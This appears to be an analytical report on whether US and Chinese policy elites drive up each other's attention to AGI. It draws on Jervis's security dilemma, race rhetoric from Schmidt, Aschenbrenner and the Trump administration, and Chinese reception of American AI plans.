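# Do American and Chinese policy elites drive up each other's attention to AGI?

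## The claim, and the theory behind it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 politicians, executives and journalists have often described the two countries as racing. Much of the recent talk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some researchers fear an attention spiral, in which American leaders speak of beating China to AGI, Chinese leaders hear them and put more money and effort into it, and Americans see the effort and speak more urgently still.

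Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cautiously state the American half of the claim. They write that China does not yet appear determined to race, but may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. This is a conjecture, and any of its several parts could be wrong.

A spiral needs four steps. First, American officials and companies give AGI more attention and cast it as a contest with China. Second, Chinese policymakers hear about this and take it seriously. Third, the Chinese state gives AGI a higher priority than it otherwise would have. Fourth, Americans notice the change in China and give AGI still more attention. If Chinese officials dismiss the American speeches as electioneering, the spiral stops at the second step. If Beijing spends more on AI purely for economic growth, American alarm at the spending is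 a reaction to China but not part of a spiral. Even when all four steps occur, the spiral can die away if each side responds to the other's alarm with a little less alarm of its own. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races make that condition exact.

Dates alone cannot show whether American and Chinese policy elites are reacting to each other or to the same events. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes how South Korea and Japan rushed into large AI investment programmes after China announced its own AI plans and AlphaGo, a computer program, beat human champions at the board game Go. The timing doesn't show whether they were reacting to China or to AlphaGo. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raises the same difficulty for Washington and Beijing. It was a common shock, an event that moved both capitals at once, so their reactions to it could easily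 look like reactions to each other.

### Where the worry came from

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that China would lead the world in AI by 2030. That September the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that the leader in AI would lead the world. Everitt and colleagues cite the remark as typical of growing rhetoric about an AI "arms race".

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), examined that rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separating the risks of the race *narrative* from the risks of an actual race. These risks included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced its ambitions. But they also thought researchers had some say in how people described the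 situation, and they looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best paper award at the conference on AI, ethics and society where they presented it.

The distinction matters because talk of a race can do harm even when nobody else is racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. They can use that argument to block a safety rule in Washington whatever Beijing is doing. An actual race also leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the rivals to work together on shared problems. Rendall and colleagues add the risks of war and of people losing control of the AI altogether. In the attention spiral, talk of a race helps to bring about an actual race, leading from the first set of harms to the second.

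By 2019 the worry had reached Washington's defence think tanks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) promoted an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that the perception of an AI race was more dangerous to countries than falling behind, because it would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems.

### What the race is supposed to be for

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. Everitt and colleagues require a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, while Rendall and colleagues compare it with the most competent humans. Superintelligence goes further: AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI as a whole, so the words in an American speech may mean something much more ordinary.)

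Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on may be an early stage of it. Some sceptics expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last.

If AI progress speeds itself up, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it, which explains why anyone would care so much about building AGI first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use "AGI Racing" to mean the view that powerful nations serve their own interests by hurrying to build AGI before their competitors. They reject this view, in part because they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly objects to the race metaphor because AI has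 no obvious end point, unlike the race to the Moon, and because new weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries with the means to build them.

### Attention, priority and the people who decide

Attention is how much notice officials and their advisers give a subject. State priority is how much money, staff, legal force and leaders' time a government commits to it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That was attention rather than priority, because the commission has no power to fund such a programme. China's 2017 plan was a state priority, because the State Council was instructing the rest of the government, but it covered AI in general. Everitt and colleagues found at the time that governments had hardly any AGI policy separate from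 their AI policy. The difference between AI and AGI matters throughout this report because government money for AI may go to factory robots, for example, rather than AGI.

A government can also pay close attention to AI without making it a high priority. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and let Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

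In China, the Communist Party sets the direction of policy. Its Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders under Xi Jinping, holds regular study sessions where experts lecture the members. State media then report what Xi said, so lower-level officials learn what the leadership cares about. The State Council turns the direction into plans and regulations. Ministries write the detailed rules and hand out funds, and local governments add their own money. Every five years, the Party leadership also proposes a national plan. The legislature approves it, and ministries and provinces then write matching plans. A phrase in a five-year plan therefore matters much more than the same phrase in a professor's newspaper column.

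Washington has no such chain of command. The White House issues executive orders and strategies, and its 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Congress writes the laws and controls spending. Commissions hold hearings and make recommendations that Congress can ignore. Private companies build the leading models and lobby all of them. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Officials in Beijing who want to know what America intends have to decide which of these sources to believe.

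### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations have long studied rivals who frighten each other without meaning to. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of this problem, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, protested that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged the British position half correct, because Germany did intend to use its fleet against Britain, but the British tended to forget that German trade and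 colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

He explained the logic with a game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters eat best if both stay at their posts and trap a stag. If one runs after a rabbit, he eats a little and the other gets nothing. Both want the stag, but they may still fail to get it because each has to trust the other to stay.

How much the hunters need to trust each other depends on how bad it is to wait alone. Suppose trapping the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, chasing a rabbit while the other waits is worth 3, both chasing rabbits is worth 2, and waiting alone is worth 1. A hunter who thinks the other will stay with probability p can expect 4p + 1(1 − p) from staying and 3p + 2(1 − p) from leaving, so staying is better when p is above one half. If waiting alone is instead a disaster, worth −7, staying is better only when p is above nine tenths.

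Race talk plausibly affects both quantities. The claim that the first country to AGI will dominate the rest makes coming second look like a disaster, and a vow to win makes American restraint look less likely. Americans had much the same argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

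This assumes that each government would prefer mutual restraint to having AGI alone. If it would rather have AGI alone, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Trust then doesn't help, although it can matter again if the game is repeated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in effect deny that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since they hold that racing is in nobody's interest. Many advocates of racing presumably disagree.

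Applying the theory to AGI raises a further problem. A battleship is both a commitment and a threat, and anyone can count battleships, but a speech about AGI is neither until someone in Beijing takes it as a sign of what America will build. The attention spiral therefore depends on a step of interpretation that the naval race did not need. The theory's record is disputed even for military rivalries. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being astonished to realise that Jervis himself did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

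### Two models of a rival

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two opposed answers to the question of whether a government should be firm or conciliatory toward a rival. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, describe them roughly as follows.

In the spiral model, the rival is frightened. A government threatens or punishes it, expecting it to behave better, but it behaves worse. The government concludes that it was too mild and punishes the rival more, and two countries with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious. A government makes a concession, hoping to satisfy it, but the rival decides that pressure works and demands more. When the government finally loses patience and issues warnings, the rival ignores them.

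Which model fits depends on the rival. According to the notes, concessions are more dangerous when the rival is strong, when it knows it has large undeclared aims, and when the thing conceded would make it even stronger. Advanced chips clearly meet the last condition, since computing power helps build the next generation of AI. A president who stops promising victory in speeches doesn't strengthen China in this way, so a hawk who objects has to argue that Beijing would read the silence as weakness.

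Some spirals involve no mistake. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, describes one kind in which each state knows that its arms threaten the other but sees no other way to be safe. The other two kinds rest on mistakes. A state may wrongly believe that others give way to threats, or it may fail to see how threatening it looks, as when American forces approached the Yalu River in 1950 without realising that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away. Errors about weapons can also drive a race. In the late 1950s leading American experts were sure that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but this "missile gap" did not exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) revisits the episode as a warning against alarmism. Better intelligence can end a race that rests on such an error, but it helps much less when two governments already understand each other correctly.

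China may also fit neither model. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that Jervis had overlooked states that are both insecure and greedy. The deterrence model, as he reads it, assumes a rival who feels secure and understands that the other side wants only to keep what it has. That assumption is doubtful for Beijing, which regularly accuses Washington of trying to contain it. Glaser also thought that a state could change course without its leaders learning anything new, because outside pressure can shift the balance between factions at home. An American speech about AGI could do this by giving a useful argument to Chinese officials and scientists who already wanted funding.

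### If American leaders talked less about winning

If American leaders stopped talking about winning for a couple of years and changed nothing else, the spiral model predicts that Chinese leaders would worry less about AGI and that Chinese commitments to it would grow more slowly. The deterrence model predicts that Beijing would see a loss of nerve, or an opening, and push harder. It is also quite possible that very little would happen, because China wants AI for its economy and its army no matter what American presidents say. In that case neither model would apply, at least to the effects of talk.

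Jervis's distinction between signals and indices gives a reason to expect a weak response. Signals depend for their meaning on an understanding between the parties, while observers trust indices because they seem inseparable from what a state can do or wants to do. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in the same roundtable as Gavin, credit Jervis with seeing early on that a signal is credible only if it comes with some costly word or deed. A government gives up almost nothing by dropping a slogan, so Chinese analysts could reasonably ignore the silence and go on counting data centres.

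By the same reasoning, they could ignore the boasting, which would break the loop at its second link. But a government that trusts a false reassurance may lose much more than the money a cautious one wastes by preparing for an empty threat. Talk of winning may therefore raise China's commitment to AGI more easily than silence could lower it.

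## What American officials and companies say about AGI and China

Chinese analysts studying American plans for AGI have a great deal to read, but most of it is about AI in general. American politicians and executives were describing AI as a contest with China years before many of them talked about AGI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did as much as anyone to start this practice.

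### From one speech to a standing position

In November 2017 Schmidt chaired both Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. That month he summarised China's new national AI plan for an audience in Washington. "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said, according to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He said the Chinese would be better than the Americans by 2025 and would dominate the AI industries by 2030, though the plan's own wording was less blunt. Schmidt compared the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which had frightened the United States into founding NASA. He said "I don't care how we get there" and wanted government and industry to respond in the same way, whether out of fear or a wish to lead.

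When an audience member asked about the next five years, Schmidt guessed that the United States and China might end up roughly level, and he found it hard to see how China could be ahead by then. But the headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented his summary of the Chinese timetable as his own prediction. Only the body of the article mentioned that he disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI isn't simply a weapon.

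In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Schmidt became its chairman. When the commission closed in October 2021, he founded a private group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with the same director and goals. The group was modelled on a Rockefeller study from the Cold War. In 2022 it warned that America was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the contest. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traced this history in 2023 and concluded that talk of an AI race had grown from "a sporadic talking point to an increasingly institutionalized position".

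Companies have used competition with China and national security as arguments against regulation. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes at a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that four competition bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill.

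The argument did not persuade everyone in Washington. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden rejected the idea that America needed its own monopolies to counter foreign ones. Schmidt's commission itself called the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms a threat to American competitiveness. As the AI Now Institute points out, China was then getting tougher on its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which made them awkward examples of the competition that regulated American firms would face.

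### Counting the race talk

For the study *Mainframes*, researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for passages that described AI development as a race between two or more parties. They sorted the passages by purpose. Most explained the state of the world, but a growing share either urged a change of policy or criticised the idea of a race. The Americans who most often invoked the race to urge change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments.

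The number of articles in these three outlets that mentioned a race kept rising, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan. So the plan did not start American talk of a race, at least in these outlets.

A follow-up study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), covered a much wider range of American news and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. Competition was the most common of its four storylines, ahead of killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush, but it appeared in only 1.3 percent of the AI articles from 2020. The count also included rivalry between companies. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses of the competition storyline, or about 30 percent, and many of those were presumably firms promoting their products. A Chinese analyst who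 sampled American news at random in 2020 would rarely have read about an AI race, though one who followed the Senate and the Pentagon, as a government analyst probably would, must have read about it more often. Both studies end before ChatGPT's release, and neither looked for mentions of AGI.

### When AGI became the prize

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that treated AGI as the whole point of the race between the United States and China. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and found AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He thought recursive self-improvement might then produce superintelligence within about a year. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to get there before China, because superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage.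 He also thought American labs guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them, and he expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028 in something like the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly for safety, because a country two years ahead could spend several months making its systems safe without losing its lead, which a country two months ahead could not do. He did not claim that China was already making an all-out effort, but he expected extraordinary efforts if and when the Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI. His call for Americans to win before then may also draw the Party's attention to AGI, particularly if prominent people share the essay. Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers that September.

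The idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI soon had official backing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made it the first of 32 recommendations. The commissioners asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which requires suppliers to fill the project's orders before any others. All twelve members of the bipartisan commission voted to approve the report, so readers in Beijing could not easily dismiss it as the work of one party.

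The evidence for the recommendation was thin. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's almost 800 pages, all in the recommendations. The commissioners did describe a Chinese drive to dominate key industries, but AI comes last in their summary, after chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. Critics also found elementary mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The definition of AGI was muddled too, since the same sentence required systems to be "as good as or better than" people and to surpass the sharpest minds at every task.

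The commission's members received classified briefings and can put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that they had none. But Chinese officials could read only the public version. Those who knew of no crash programme at home would have seen an official American body propose an American one without naming anything China had done to provoke it. They might reasonably have concluded that the Americans wanted AGI for reasons unrelated to China.

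### The White House takes up the race

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked companies and the public what should go into a national AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes two of the replies. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train its models on copyrighted material, presenting both as ways to stay ahead of China. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for tighter controls on chip exports and government testing of powerful models. Companies could evidently use China to argue for more government intervention as well as less.

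Politicians mostly cited competition with China as a reason for less regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it America would lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In the opening remarks transcribed in Rev's *Senate Commerce Hearing on AI Strategy*, a speaker warned that European-style rules would cede "important ground to adversarial nations like China". The same speaker then described China's plans to embed AI in manufacturing, agriculture, robotics and services, without mentioning AGI.

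The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. BGR's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), from a Washington lobbying firm, describes the change from the Biden years as a move from oversight to deregulation and innovation. The White House defined winning as having the largest AI ecosystem, not as reaching AGI first. It expected the largest ecosystem to bring the power to set global standards, along with economic and military benefits. This was a much more ordinary contest than Aschenbrenner's, though the plan's title does little to help foreign readers tell the two apart.

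### From "hoax" to guardrails

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a coordinated slowdown to give developers more time to evaluate new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported him. But on 14 September President Trump dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He then hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect regulate itself.

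On 4 October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and named it the Super Intelligence Force, after the White House's new term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump as saying its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Pentagon's chief technology officer is one of its three vice chairs. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

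The task force does have a safety role. Clayton promised a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). Under its charter, members are to plan for threats that AI makes possible "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". But Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and said that no American should think Amodei's slowdown is a good strategy.

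Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the announcement within a day in a one-sentence English story, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The headline made clear that the subject was AI, which readers could not assume from the name "Super Intelligence Force".

Trump softened a little in November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided that they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The condition about China matters more than the change of tone because it makes American safety rules depend on how well China is doing. By that condition, the closer China gets, the fewer rules Trump can accept.

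### Who gains from the race

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks this reasoning has helped companies that want to avoid regulation and politicians who want a simple story. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

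Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads soon disappear. Well-designed rules can help an industry by reducing uncertainty, as he thinks environmental standards did for carmakers. A country that drops its safeguards makes it easier for its enemies to use AI for disinformation or biological weapons, and may eventually deploy an AGI that nobody can control. If both countries follow the reasoning he rejects, the result is what he calls mutually assured deregulation.

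The point about security is strong, but a hawk would reply that the shrinking gap is the best possible reason not to slow down, since the rival is only two percent behind. The prospect of recursive self-improvement would strengthen that reply.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues more broadly that because the promise of AGI lies too far in the future for anyone to check, it keeps investment flowing and makes regulation look obsolete. That fits some of the industry's talk about the destiny of civilisation, but not Aschenbrenner, who gave a date.

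The reply to these criticisms is that the competition is real, whoever profits from it. China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI, and its laboratories, including DeepSeek, have come close to the American ones, so the companies didn't invent a rival. But this doesn't show that China is racing to AGI in particular. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls that story "powerful, yet misleading", because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first.

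The events of autumn 2026 are also evidence against the idea that race talk is merely a lobbying tactic. Company leaders asked for a slowdown, which they had little reason to do if they were using China only to escape oversight. However, a coordinated slowdown might have benefited the firms already in front. The government refused the request, and Clayton's stated reason was the danger of not being first.

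## How American statements reach Chinese decision-makers

When Jay Clayton tells an American newspaper that it is risky not to be first in AI, members of China's Politburo probably hear about it only if someone else reads the interview, decides that it matters and passes it on. That person could be a journalist at Xinhua, a scholar who studies foreign policy documents, a scientist on a ministry's advisory committee or a professor who lectures the leadership.

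Only parts of this route leave a public record. Xinhua's English story about the Super Intelligence Force shows that the agency noticed the announcement, but the story was presumably meant for foreigners. Chinese officials also receive internal briefings, and outsiders mostly have to infer what these contain about American AI policy. Lectures and journal articles are much easier to study.

### What one group of lawmakers heard

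In autumn 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions. The translated text, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), shows American material reaching Chinese decision-makers.

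Tan told the lawmakers that an American research plan of October 2016 had emphasised general AI, and that the Trump administration's first defence strategy relied on technologies such as AI to win future wars. He repeated Putin's line that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, without naming Putin. He also cited LinkedIn figures showing more than 850,000 AI professionals in the United States and a little over 50,000 in China, and a University of Oxford report that put China's AI capabilities at roughly half of America's.

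The Oxford report was presumably *Deciphering China's AI Dream* by Jeffrey Ding, who also edits the newsletter that first published part of Tan's lecture in English. If so, a Western estimate of China's weakness reached Chinese officials, and American readers then received it as news of what those officials were hearing.

Details of American statements can change before they reach Chinese decision-makers. Tan described three phases of AI that he credited to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and called the last one "autonomous intelligence". That sounds much more like a weapon than DARPA's own term, which, as his translators pointed out, was about adapting to context.

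Tan said that general AI was still in its starting phase, and he thought many people were wrong to expect it very quickly. But he also called the move from specialised to general AI an inevitable trend, and all three of his examples were foreign: the American research plan, DeepMind's ambitions and a new Microsoft laboratory with more than 100 scientists. So news of American interest in general AI reached Chinese lawmakers, along with advice to be patient. We can only guess whether it changed any of their minds. It can't have influenced the State Council's 2017 plan, which was by then more than a year old.

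### The scientists in between

Tan belonged to a fairly small group of senior scientists who advise the Chinese state on AI. In November 2017 the science ministry announced a committee of 27 advisers to help carry out the new plan. According to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, 17 belonged to China's two elite academies of science and engineering and five came from industry. The chairman, Pan Yunhe, also headed an AI advisory group at the Ministry of Education (2018). Murphy found Chinese press reports of only one later event that the whole committee attended, so the members' other connections may have mattered more than the committee.

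*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) recounts that one of the 27, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, later briefed a Politburo study session, chaired by Xi Jinping, in April 2025. This shows that a ministry's adviser can reach the Politburo. We can only infer that such advisers relay American speeches, because Zheng could have spent the session on Chinese robotics.

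Scientists like these read American research papers, so they don't depend on American politicians to tell them what American laboratories are doing. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, compared the topics that researchers in each country published on in English. In the 2000s the Chinese mix of topics was closer to the American mix of the 1990s than to that of the 2000s, and after 2010 the two countries' mixes became very similar. A Chinese computer scientist probably learns little about American AI from a senator's warning about China, but may learn something about American intentions that they can tell a minister.

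### AlphaGo, the Obama reports and the 2017 plan

The best-documented case of possible American influence is the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan. In March 2016 AlphaGo, which Google's subsidiary DeepMind had built in London, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. That October the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI, along with the research plan that Tan later cited. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, the world's best player. The State Council completed its plan on 8 July and released it on 20 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

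Many writers have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The most direct evidence comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. They told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan, as Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI when a Western machine beat the best Asian players* reported at the time. The professors were in a position to know, but they were anonymous, and much of the later commentary traces back to the Times article.

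Commentators also disagree about which AlphaGo match prompted the plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* names Lee Sedol's defeat, whereas the investor Kai-Fu Lee names Ke Jie's. Ke Jie lost only weeks before the State Council finished the plan, which left very little time for Chinese officials to agree on such a long document. If AlphaGo did prompt the plan, it was probably through the earlier match, against Lee Sedol.

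If AlphaGo alarmed Beijing, Beijing was reacting to what a machine could do, which Jervis would have called an index, and not to an American statement. The result would have been the same if American leaders had said nothing about AI.

The October 2016 reports are a better test of whether American statements influence China, although they set out research priorities rather than vowing to beat China. CNAS's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) made the strongest claim for their influence. A later study from Lancaster University, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, repeats the argument that the two countries' plans had similar main objectives and detailed recommendations, and adds that many Chinese strategists took the reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. Some Chinese scholars also describe China as following.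 In *我国人工智能如何实现战略突破* ("How China Can Achieve a Strategic Breakthrough in AI"), 江, 熊 and 张 (2020) wrote that China had kept closely in step with the rest of the world when it issued its plan a year after the American one.

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) itself gives some support to this. Near the beginning, it says that the major developed countries are hurrying out AI plans to take the lead in a new round of international competition, though that passage doesn't single out the United States. The resemblance between the plans is weaker evidence than it looks, because any government that asks its experts how to promote AI is likely to hear about basic research, talent and technical standards.

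China was also making AI plans before the Obama reports came out. In May 2016 it issued a three-year plan for the AI industry that covered smart homes, self-driving cars and robots. CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, calls it one of China's earliest national strategies for the industry. In July the State Council (2016) approved a five-year plan for science and innovation. That plan included a focus on AI, according to AIhub's *AI scientific policies in China* (2020).

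That same month, according to Tan, Xi said that AI would profoundly change the life of human society and change the world. The 2017 plan's first sentence is almost identical to this statement, which Xi made three months before the White House published anything on AI.

All of this came after Lee Sedol's defeat, so it doesn't rule out AlphaGo as a cause. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu and Zhu, 2020), written by experts who had worked on the plan, dates it 2015–2030, which hints at an earlier start. But 2015 may just be a convenient starting point for a 15-year period.

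The American reports could still have made AI a higher priority in China. Early in 2017, China added AI to its national innovation strategy to 2030, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*. An American strategy published a few months earlier would have been useful to anyone arguing for the addition.

The plan's English translators thought its main causes were domestic. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Creemers denied that the plan was a moonshot and compared it to a wish list for Santa. He thought its drafters were mostly concerned with China's own problems, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population, crowded cities and unaccountable civil servants. Triolo and Webster thought the science ministry, whose influence was waning, had driven the plan to stay relevant,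 and the ministry did get a new office to promote it.

New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Ish and colleagues found no sudden change in research either. The number of English-language AI papers from China grew by about a third each year until 2008, when it caught up with American output, and by 7 or 8 percent a year after that. But the data stop in 2018, too early to show much of the research the plan funded.

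China would most likely have had a national AI plan by about 2020 even without AlphaGo or the Obama reports. AlphaGo probably brought the plan forward, and the reports probably helped its supporters argue for a high rank and gave them a model for some of the contents. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces China's faith in technology back to Deng Xiaoping, who made science the driver of his modernisation programme after 1978. Even earlier, in 1957, Mao measured China against America when he promised to "overtake Britain and catch up with the United States".

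### The United States in Chinese military journals

The Lancaster study looks at a different group of Chinese readers. Its researchers searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title. They found 140, published between 1988 and 2022, read them all, and used software to count words. Most of the articles' authors worked for military institutes, universities and companies.

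Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Chinese authors treat America as a benchmark, a model to copy and a cause of anxiety. The first article, from 1988, described American software for military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015, shortly after the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping America's military lead through new technology. Chinese authors were plainly responding to his announcement. The most cited article, however, is about AlphaGo and its military uses.

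The Chinese authors are frank about their country's weaknesses. One article describes the military's development of AI as "relatively lagging behind" and its use of AI in training as "relatively weak". Another ranks China behind the United States, Israel and Russia in practical applications. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University wrote in 2016 that China could gradually catch up in older military technologies but that AI was different: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Americans a similar reason to hurry. But most of the Chinese authors wanted to narrow the gap rather than overtake the United States.

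These articles are good evidence that Chinese defence experts follow American AI policy closely, but much weaker evidence of what the government thinks. The researchers say that the articles don't represent the military's official position. People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, so a search of this kind mostly finds enthusiasts. One exception is a 2022 article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI based on vague hopes could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

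The researchers go beyond their evidence when they conclude that China "swiftly emulated" the Obama reports, since articles in military journals can't show why the State Council adopted a mostly civilian plan. They also date Ke Jie's defeat to early 2016, more than a year too early. The articles cover military AI in general, so they can't show how their writers would react to American talk of AGI.

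### The American threat as an argument for money

In 2017, Wang Li wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" with American military AI. Wang worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company that stood to gain from such an effort. Wang may have been sincere, and so may Jacob Helberg, the commissioner with a tie to Palantir, when he warned about China. But an opportunist would have written much the same sentence as a sincere expert, so the quotation shows that the argument was in use but doesn't show whether Wang believed it.

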